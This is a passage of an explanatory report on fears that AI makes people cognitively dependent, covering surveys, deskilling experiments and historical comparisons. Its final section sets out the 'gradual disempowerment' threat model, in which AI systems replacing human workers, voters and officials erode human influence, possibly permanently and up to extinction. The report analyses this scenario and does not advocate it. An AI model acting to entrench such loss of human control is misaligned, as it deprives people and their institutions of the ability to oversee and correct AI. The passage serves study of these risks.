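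Eileen Yam, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films in which machines turn on people. She didn't mention any film about people becoming helpless. Some respondents may have named *WALL-E*, but it evidently didn't stand out. Films seem to have had little influence on people's most common worry about AI, that it will make them dependent.

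### What counts as worried

In November and December 2025, Anthropic had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. Participants marked which of 20 possible harms personally concerned them and rated how worried they were on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64%, cognitive dependency 56% and misinformation 52%. None of the other 17 worried a majority.

Anthropic defined "worried" broadly, counting the top four points of a five-point scale, starting from "somewhat worried". Its 56% therefore includes people who are only a little bothered by the idea of a future in which nobody can think for themselves, as well as people who dread it. The figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's 51%, which counts only people who were very or extremely concerned. Including Pew's "somewhat concerned" respondents, the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's definition, gives 82%.

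The surveys' wording probably explains much of the gap between 82% and 56%. Losing some ability to do things on one's own is milder than being unable to think for oneself, and more people will find it plausible. Pew also asked about society, while Anthropic's participants had to mark a harm as a personal concern. And people may pass over a harm in a list of 20 that they would have considered in a list of two.

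The two surveys also ranked jobs and dependence differently. In Anthropic's survey, more people worried about jobs than about dependency, but in Pew's open-ended answers, 22% wrote about dependence, laziness or thinking less and only 9% about job loss. The form of the question can't fully explain this, because jobs came far ahead in the study of 330 Americans described earlier, which was also open-ended. Timing may have contributed. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and Pew's survey came near the start of that rise. Another possible reason is that people think of what will happen to human character when asked about "risks for society" and of jobs when asked about themselves.

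### Who would miss AI tomorrow?

To find out whether the fear comes from experience, Anthropic also asked participants how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about cognitive dependency said they would feel significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

Out of every 100 Americans, roughly 45 worry about dependency but could do without AI, and 11 worry and would have real trouble without it. Another 15 would have trouble but don't worry, and 29 don't worry and could do without it. So about 42% of the people who would feel significant disruption are worried, compared with about 61% of everyone else. Anthropic concludes that cognitive dependency is so far mostly an "anticipatory fear", meaning that people fear what AI will do to them rather than what it has already done.

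The fear is also less common among people who use AI more. Of those who use it at work every day, 46% worry about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never use it at work. This seems to further support Anthropic's reading, since people with the most experience of AI might know best whether it is weakening them.

But the same survey gives a reason to doubt that. The gap for job loss is also 16 points, between 54% of people who use AI at work daily and 70% of people who don't use AI. People who use AI every day for both work and personal life worry less about every harm on the list, including those they couldn't learn about from their own use. Nearly two-thirds of them describe themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Kennedy and colleagues found a similar pattern in general attitudes. Among people who interact with AI several times a day, 42% are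 more concerned than excited about it, compared with 62% of those who interact with it less than several times a week. Frequent users like AI more, and that seems enough to explain why fewer of them fear dependence.

Fear of dependence could also make people less dependent. A student who is afraid of losing the ability to write may avoid chatbots, and would then feel no disruption if they disappeared. That student would appear in Anthropic's figures as worried but not dependent, which would not show that the worry was unfounded, since the worry is what prevented the dependence.

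Disruption is also a poor measure of lost skill. A translator who uses AI to handle three times as many documents would struggle to keep up without it, but might still translate as well as ever. A teenager who never learned to plan an essay would feel no disruption from losing AI if no essay was due. The question comes closer to measuring dependence than lost skill, and it only measures how dependent people think they are.

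That matters because people who hand over a skill also lose the chance to notice that it has gone. The 15 in every 100 who would feel disruption but don't worry might be using a good tool sensibly, as most people use electricity, or they might be the people the fear is about. Only tests of what people can do without the AI could tell these groups apart, and a survey can't include one. Worry and reported dependence do mostly occur in different people, as the anticipatory reading holds, but this doesn't show that the worry is mistaken.

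### Afraid for other people

Anthropic's test compares how worried people are with how dependent they themselves would be, so it can misclassify the fear of people who worry about someone else's dependence. Participants marked the harms that personally concerned them, but a grandmother can be personally concerned about her grandchildren. If she has never used a chatbot but has watched a grandson use one for every piece of homework, she would report worry but no disruption. Her fear of dependence would look anticipatory even though she had seen it happen to her grandson.

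We don't know how many people are like her, but some evidence suggests she isn't unusual. Educators were the second most worried occupational group in the survey, after people in arts and design. In Anthropic's interviews, they were also far more likely than average to report first-hand experience of cognitive atrophy, presumably because they had seen it in their students.

People in an Elon University poll judged AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on everyone else. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 who used chatbots or similar systems. Of all adults, 55% were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. Among the users, however, 42% said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and 8% said it had made it worse.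 For creativity, the figures were 45% and 8%.

The pessimistic figure comes from a question that surveyed all adults, and the positive one from a question for AI users only. The questions also cover different times, and AI could have helped so far but still do harm later. Even so, the contrast is large, and worries about work show a similar one. Quinnipiac University found that over 70% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

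One explanation is vanity, since people tend to think they are better than average at most things. Someone who uses a chatbot lazily may remember the few times they argued with it, so the loss could be real and the 42% wrong about themselves. Another explanation is that people know their own lives but get their ideas about everyone else's from the news, which would make the 55% too pessimistic.

A third possibility is that both groups are roughly right, because they have different people in mind. Adults who learned to think before AI existed may well have gained from it, while children who never have to finish a task themselves may not. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Yam for 80,000 Hours, said he had never felt more mentally active than since he began working with AI for hours every day. The public's fear of weakened abilities didn't match his experience at all, and he could relate to it only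 when he imagined his own child growing up able to delegate everything. Neither survey of the American public could test this for young children, because Anthropic's included no one under 16 and Elon's included only adults.

The public seems to think of education as a special case. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in education, compared with 55% for their own day-to-day lives and 45% for health care.

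### What users notice in themselves

Alongside the positive answers about critical thinking, 39% of the users Rainie and Anderson surveyed said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Their fear doesn't seem to be only about the future, since they describe a change they believe has already begun.

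It's also hard to reconcile with the 8% who said their critical thinking had got worse. Even if all of them were among the 39%, about 31% of all users felt they were becoming too dependent but did not think their reasoning had got worse. They might be right, because a person can rely on AI out of habit and still be able to do without it. They might also feel guilty about taking shortcuts that do them no harm. Or they may have noticed the habit but missed a decline in ability, which is harder to see. Two-thirds of users said they checked AI's accuracy against other sources, so by their own account many of them have not stopped thinking.

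Few users seemed to feel helpless. Only 7% said that thinking about AI made them feel obsolete always or very often, and 5% said it made them feel useless that often. Curiosity was much more common, at 45%.

Regular use of AI doesn't make people confident about its effect on humanity in general. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports a survey with the research firm SSRS in which 37% of American adults used AI daily. Of these, 46% thought AI would make people better at solving problems and 39% thought it would make them better at making decisions. They were more pessimistic about relationships, where 53% expected AI to make people worse and 12% expected it to make them better. The institute and SSRS also interviewed some of the participants aged 18 to 29. Several had noticed wider changes, such as impatience, an unwillingness to learn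 by trial and error, and caring more about the result than how one gets there. These describe how other people behave now, so again they don't fit neatly into either experience or anticipation.

Americans report one kind of helplessness from daily life, but it concerns control over AI and has little to do with skill. In the 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control over how it was used, up from 55% the year before. In 2019, 62% of British participants disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one told Cave and colleagues that "politicians and business never listen". Like the German actor who felt powerless about AI's effect on society, these people may be capable of managing their own affairs.

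### Younger adults and the trend

Younger Americans worry more than older ones that AI will make people less able. In June 2025, 57% of adults under 30 were highly concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over. The gap was wider for creativity, which 61% of the younger group and 42% of the older group expected AI to worsen. Some of that gap exists because older people more often said they weren't sure.

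General concern about AI showed the opposite age pattern at the time. Among adults under 30, 47% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 56% of those 65 and over. Young adults were less wary of AI overall but more worried about the loss of abilities, so this fear is more than a general dislike of AI.

A third of adults under 30 said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 19% of those 65 and over. So the age group that uses AI more worries more about lost abilities, while Anthropic found that people who use it more worry less about dependency. Both can be true if people learn to fear dependence by watching others. A 20-year-old student who avoids AI still has classmates who rely on it, while a retired person who avoids it may rarely see it used. Nobody has published figures comparing users and non-users of the same age, which would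 test this explanation. Young people could also worry more because they have more years ahead in which they could become helpless.

By 2026, young people had also become gloomier about AI in general. In Pew Research Center figures reported in ThePrint's *Young Americans see more risk than reward in AI* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up 8 points from a year earlier. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are now the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Worry about jobs may account for much of this. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, the highest share of any generation. But people under 30 also largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection scarcer, according to Axios'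 *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

Concern among adults as a whole jumped between 2022 and 2023, then levelled off. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

The jump came between December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, and August 2023, and this timing suggests that experience had little to do with it. The share of people who said they interacted with AI several times a day or more was 27% in December 2022 and 22% in February 2024, so the contact they were aware of didn't grow to match. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI did grow, from 26% to 33% between the surveys on either side of the jump. This supports the anticipatory reading, though only for concern about AI in general.

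Yam looked for comparable anxiety about the internet's effects in Pew's polling from 1999, when about 40% of Americans were online, and didn't find it. Sixty-two per cent said they liked having access to so much information. This suggests that people don't always fear a new technology at first and then get used to it, though the comparison is imperfect because the question she cites was about access to information, not lost abilities. Concern about AI also hasn't faded in the three years since it jumped.

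Pessimism about AI and use of it rose together in Quinnipiac's polls. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Most of that 11-point rise came from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell by 7 points and the share who expected more good than harm fell by 4.

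Americans have also become slightly less sure that they will keep important decisions to themselves. The share who told Pew Research Center that they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them fell from 63% in August 2024 to 54% ten months later. The share who expected to trust it stayed at 13%, so those who changed their minds seem to have moved only to "not sure".

All of these trends concern AI in general, or jobs, harm and trust. Pew's question about people's ability to do things on their own has only one result, from June 2025, and Anthropic describes its late-2025 survey as a baseline for later ones. The polls so far therefore can't show whether the fear of dependence has grown with general pessimism or faded as more people used AI and found they could still think.

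## Does relying on AI weaken people's abilities?

People who let AI do a task for them tend to do worse at it shortly afterwards than people who never had the help, and those who are still learning learn less. Experiments support both points fairly well. It is much less certain whether experienced people lose their skills, and hardly anyone has studied whether lost skills can be regained. A lot depends on how people use AI, since those who ask for hints or explanations often do about as well afterwards as those who worked alone.

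### Three effects that look alike

Suppose parking cameras stop working one morning. One driver parks badly that day because she is used to the screen, but by the end of the week she parks as well as ever. Another has only ever parked with a camera and never learned to judge the distance. A third parked well without a camera for 20 years, then relied on one for ten and lost the skill. All three scrape a bumper on the first day, so a test that day wouldn't show how they differ.

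*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" more narrowly to mean the loss of a skill someone once had. It treats that loss as the easiest kind of harm to notice, because earlier results show what the person could do, and in principle the easiest to repair, because the person can resume practising. Most experiments test people minutes after taking the AI away, so they are better at detecting a problem than identifying which one it is.

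### Minutes after the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. For the fractions, the researchers had given GPT-5 the correct answers, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and both groups answered three final questions alone. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

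| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: never had AI | Solved: had just lost AI | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: had just lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions before giving anyone AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could be due to chance.

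How people used the AI mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so more motivated people may have chosen hints, although all of these groups did about equally well on the earlier test.

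The skipping is arguably more worrying than the wrong answers. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem had decided not to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, which makes unaided work feel harder and the next request for help more tempting. But participants earned a flat fee of about $3 however they did, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem under those conditions might persist with something that matters. The researchers didn't retest anyone the next day, so the effect could have worn off by then.

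*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. When the researchers made help easier to get, people used more of it, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. The effect doesn't always appear. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's results while they had it and made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards.

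### Students who don't learn

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school experiment, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, pupils had a lesson from a teacher, practised, and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not answers.

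Pupils who used GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those with textbooks, but 17% lower in the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both groups were doing very well. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on individuals and organisations, also distinguishes what people can do with AI from the competence they keep.

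The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, while the researchers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions. Some pupils may therefore have done badly because they copied mistakes. Copied mistakes can't fully explain such effects, though, because people in the fraction experiments also did worse after using an AI that had the right answers.

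Pupils with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. People who don't know that they have failed to learn something have no reason to go back and learn it. However, the experiment covered one subject in one school, and the exams came straight after practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment, supported by Anthropic, on adults learning at work. It had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower on average. They weren't significantly faster at the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask.

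The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six patterns.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
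| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and only two people used the method in the last row, too few to show that it works. But people who handed everything over finished only a few minutes faster than those who asked about concepts, and they scored far lower. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that write code without needing detailed questions, because composing a question makes people think about the task.

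Studies that follow students for more than an afternoon lack random assignment. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) on 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. Students chose whether to adopt AI, and those already losing interest in school may have adopted it sooner.

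*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Together with the Chinese results, this is the best evidence so far that the effect on learning lasts beyond a single lesson.

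AI may also leave some learners behind while others excel. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on an online practice site that doesn't police AI use, and checked who reached international contests that forbid it. The results fit the idea that the qualifying rounds let through people who use AI to add to their practice and stop those who use it to avoid practising. Both groups can submit equally good work online.

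### AI that helps people learn

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) compared maths hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors and with no help, in an experiment with 274 people. Learners who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those without help. Learners with ChatGPT's hints improved slightly more than those with tutors' hints, but the difference could be due to chance.

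Different comparison groups may explain why this result seems to contradict the Turkish experiment, in which even GPT Tutor did not improve exam results. The Turkish pupils without AI had just had a lesson and still had their notes and textbooks, while the comparison group in the ChatGPT study had no help. So a good hint is much better than no help, but it may be no better than a decent textbook.

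*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports encouraging results from an AI mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students. The scheme's rules barred the AI from giving answers and required it to ask students about their strategy and progress. Like GPT Tutor and the hints that some people requested in the fraction experiment, it left students to do the work themselves.

A more advanced model doesn't seem to help learning much by itself. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools results from many studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer courses. The version that protects learning is also less convenient, and a student who is stuck can usually open one that just gives the answer.

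### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Nearly all of these studies are about people who were still learning. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the most cited evidence for the loss of an established skill. Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen while they examine a patient's bowel. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

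The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance.

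The drop has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The mix of patients also changed. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come in.

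The detection rate with AI is also puzzling, because doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved a few months earlier, before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A simpler possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors may have lost little or no skill.

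*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published criticism and adds that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which it regards as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The speed of the change is another reason for doubt, since skills built over decades are unlikely to disappear in three months.

Attention can change that fast. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who expect a prompt become less focused and motivated without one. If so, these doctors are more like the driver who parks badly for a few days than the one who has lost the skill.

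### Essays, brain scans and pilots

News reports about AI and the brain often rely on an experiment from the MIT Media Lab. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while an EEG recorded electrical activity in their brains. According to the summary in *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. Members of this group also had trouble recalling their own essays and felt little ownership of them. *PAUSE* adds that some effects lingered when they later wrote unaided. The MIT team called this "cognitive debt".

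In a published critique, *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object to the small sample, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results, and doubt that others could reproduce the analyses. Lower brain activity while a machine writes the essay also does not necessarily mean that the brain has become weaker. Only the lingering effects would suggest harm, and the evidence for them comes from the same small experiment.

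Aviation has had automation for longer. *The enrichment paradox*, which proposed the model of fading abilities described earlier, cites a study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilot. The model's estimates suggest that pilots' skills fade about 25 times more slowly than students' exam knowledge. But those estimates are based partly on the 17% drop among Turkish pupils, which the model treats as forgetting even though the pupils had mostly failed to learn the material. Its rates may therefore be unreliable.

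### Taking the work back

Some evidence bears on the last step of the fear, at least on whether people can still check AI's work. The programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise it. Anthropic says it ran the experiment partly because people will still have to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high.

*Brainrot* describes a similar result from a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants who took on unfamiliar data science tasks. Consultants with AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions and spotting the AI's limitations, and they were more confident in what it could do.

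Shen and Tamkin also found by accident that it is hard to stop people using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. This suggests that a rule requiring people to practise unaided will need enforcement. It doesn't prove that the programmers couldn't have managed without AI, because they were paid a flat fee and had good reason to finish quickly.

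*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, notes that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would be ready when it failed. Aviation responded while many pilots could still fly by hand. A profession that waited until its experienced members retired would have fewer people to teach the rest.

Teachers' own reliance on AI may be part of that problem. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports on an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey, described in a draft called "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths experiment, thinks teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. Pupils could then learn less even if they never use a chatbot themselves.

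None of these studies measures how long people take to recover a skill after leaving it to AI for months or years. This is the biggest gap in the evidence for the fear, because losing a skill would be a mere inconvenience if people could regain it with a few weeks' practice.

### The argument of "Brainrot"

Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, argue that people who work on AI safety have overlooked both deskilling and addiction, even though the public worries about them. By addiction they mean a habit that people repeatedly fail to control and continue despite serious harm. Someone who has lost a skill needs AI to do the task, while someone who is addicted may still have the skill but can't stop using AI. Addiction to AI is not yet a formal diagnosis, and they acknowledge that most studies of it rely on self-reports.

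To measure the neglect, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for keywords in the technical documents that seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, published with their models from 2022 to 2025. They then read the passages to check that the words had the relevant meaning. The developers regularly mentioned hate speech, dangerous content, malicious use and false information, but mentioned effects on users' thinking and mental health far less often.

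They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. They found none on deskilling in any year, and two on addiction.

The search behind these striking numbers was narrow. Its published keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and none of them appears in the abstract of Shen and Tamkin's paper, which is plainly about the subject. Researchers in this field also tend to publish elsewhere. The colonoscopy study appeared in a medical journal and the Turkish one in a general science journal. So the search shows neglect by the technical AI community, but it is weak evidence about researchers as a whole. Companies haven't ignored the subject entirely either, since Anthropic supported the programming experiment.

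Chalkidis and Søgaard offer several explanations. Laws push companies to focus on other risks, and a slur in a chatbot's reply is easier to detect than a slow change in the person reading it. Companies also have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. They propose training AI to ask users questions before answering, and enforcing time limits for vulnerable people. They note with some irony that Anthropic lets Claude end certain conversations for the sake of the model's welfare, while users have no similar protection.

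Its account of the evidence is sometimes too confident. It says that AI substantially reduced the Polish doctors' ability, but Budzyń and colleagues say only that it might have. Even without that overstatement, uncertainty about a possible harm to a billion users is a good reason to study deskilling.

### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

Similar fears are at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates describes a king warning the inventor of writing that it would make people forgetful. The king may have been right, since few people today can recite a long poem from memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back.

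Calculators did less harm than many teachers feared. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the American fourth grade (about age nine), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. *Brainrot* accepts that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. As with AI, the danger seems greatest for people who are still learning.

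The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that, among 50 drivers, those who had used it most had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, the heaviest users had declined the most. That is a very small sample, and even if the finding is right, most of those drivers presumably still reach their destinations.

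*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the evidence from earlier technologies mostly suggests they did no lasting harm to people's abilities, and that the evidence that AI does such harm is still thin by comparison. Each earlier technology took over one fairly narrow skill and freed people to use others. On this view, people who stop writing routine code or emails will also use other skills instead.

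*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that losing a narrow skill is tolerable when the tool is very reliable and its mistakes do little harm. A calculator meets those conditions, but AI systems can take over reasoning, writing and judgement together, and they still make mistakes in all of them. People also use critical thinking to decide whether to trust an answer, so losing it would affect far more than the tasks they had handed over.

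As AI improves, the point about mistakes will matter less, but the point about breadth will still apply, because even a perfectly reliable system that does all of someone's reasoning leaves fewer other skills to move on to than a calculator does. But nobody has yet shown that losses in one skill spread to others. The experiments test people on the same task they used AI for, either fractions or Trio. The increase in skipped problems is the closest evidence, since a habit of giving up could affect everything a person does, but Liu and colleagues measured it only on the same kind of task.

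### No generation to compare

No study follows a whole society, or a generation from childhood to work. The Chinese data cover 30 months, and the tutoring data cover ten years, but ChatGPT existed for only the last few. Children who started school in the autumn after ChatGPT came out are still in primary school.

Such a study will also become harder to do, because researchers need to compare people who use AI with people who don't, and the few who still avoid it in ten years will probably be unusual in other ways. Comparing today's children with their parents at the same age wouldn't solve this, because phones, the pandemic and changes in teaching have also affected the children.

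Average test scores wouldn't show whether AI is making a society helpless. A country can keep its power grid running if a few thousand engineers know how, even if everyone else has forgotten how it works. Average ability could fall a long way without endangering the grid, and the grid could be in danger while average ability held steady, if those engineers retired and nobody replaced them.

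## How do researchers think humanity could lose influence gradually?

People could lose influence over society even if they kept all their skills. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on people, and that this pressure to serve them will weaken as AI takes over the work. Critics reply that people would resist, or that those who own and govern the AI systems would stay in charge. The argument is stronger for most people losing influence than for everyone losing it, and its claim that the loss would be permanent has the least support.

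### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin with two reasons why large institutions serve human interests tolerably well, even though nobody fully controls them. The first is that people control institutions deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to function, which gives people unplanned influence over them. For example, a factory owner has to pay workers enough to turn up, even if he cares nothing for them, and a ruler who despises the public still needs police officers who will follow orders.

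AI could weaken the influence people have as workers, voters and shoppers. If machines run a factory, its owner can ignore the workers, and a strike won't stop production. People may still vote and shop, but doing so achieves less when they contribute little that anyone needs. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this gradual loss with the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. Their account requires only that AI can do most jobs better or more cheaply than people, and that anyone who keeps using people loses out to competitors. It doesn't require a leap in AI's abilities or an AI system that plots against people.

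### Wages, ideas and taxes

Most people's influence over the economy comes from their work. They can withhold their labour, and their spending gives companies a reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace workers and the people who make economic decisions, such as managers and investors. Most workers replaced by earlier machines found other jobs, but this argument assumes that AI will learn the new jobs too. Companies run by AI might then mostly trade with one another in chips, electricity and data centres, and people would become a minor group of customers.

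The early stages may look quite ordinary. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. An accountant might lose clients to another accountant who uses AI to serve five times as many. Humans as a group would have lost no influence, but fewer of them would hold it.

The argument about culture is that the need to keep people alive and working has limited how far any culture could drift. A sect that banned farming, for example, would starve. Tom Davidson, a researcher who rejects much of the thesis, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper. Once machines do the farming, an idea that harms people can spread without weakening the society that adopts it. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and some of it might hold their attention by exploiting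 their weaknesses.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments have fallen because soldiers wouldn't fire on a crowd, but an automated security force would fire. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages also has less to lose if its citizens are poor or badly educated. Several governments that live on oil money have stayed rich and undemocratic for decades, which gives some idea of the result. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil.

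Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such reliance could become hard to undo. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, the people in it become less able to exercise it. Eventually they lack the expertise and standing to challenge the AI's decisions, although they keep their votes and official titles. This is where lost skills matter most in the academic argument, because people will struggle to contest decisions they can't understand.

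### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. As a rough illustration, a country's banks and insurers might replace most of their staff with AI. Their profits would rise, and the government would collect less tax from wages and more from these companies, so ministers would listen carefully when the companies asked for looser rules on automation. The companies could also pay for AI-made films and news that make human clerks seem old-fashioned, and voters would then object less when hospitals and courts replaced their staff too.

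The same links undermine the obvious remedies. People who lose their wages could vote for higher taxes on AI, but that works only if the state still answers to voters. If it doesn't, they could organise protests, which is harder when AI systems influence what they believe and whom they talk to.

In *Also very rough response*, an online exchange with some of the paper's authors, Davidson asked why the three systems wouldn't support one another instead, since they start out in fairly good condition. Prosperous citizens can defend their votes and use them to protect their incomes. One possible answer is that AI puts pressure on all three systems at once and may weaken each before the others can help. Whether it does depends on how strong the pressure is, which nobody has measured.

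### Whether people could take their influence back

People often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they can never realistically take their influence back.

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be both global and permanent. The people who wanted to reverse it would have little money or political influence, and striking would achieve little because machines would do their jobs. A company or country that went back to relying on people would fall behind those that didn't. The process could end in extinction, because people need land, food and energy, and an economy run by machines might use those resources for other things.

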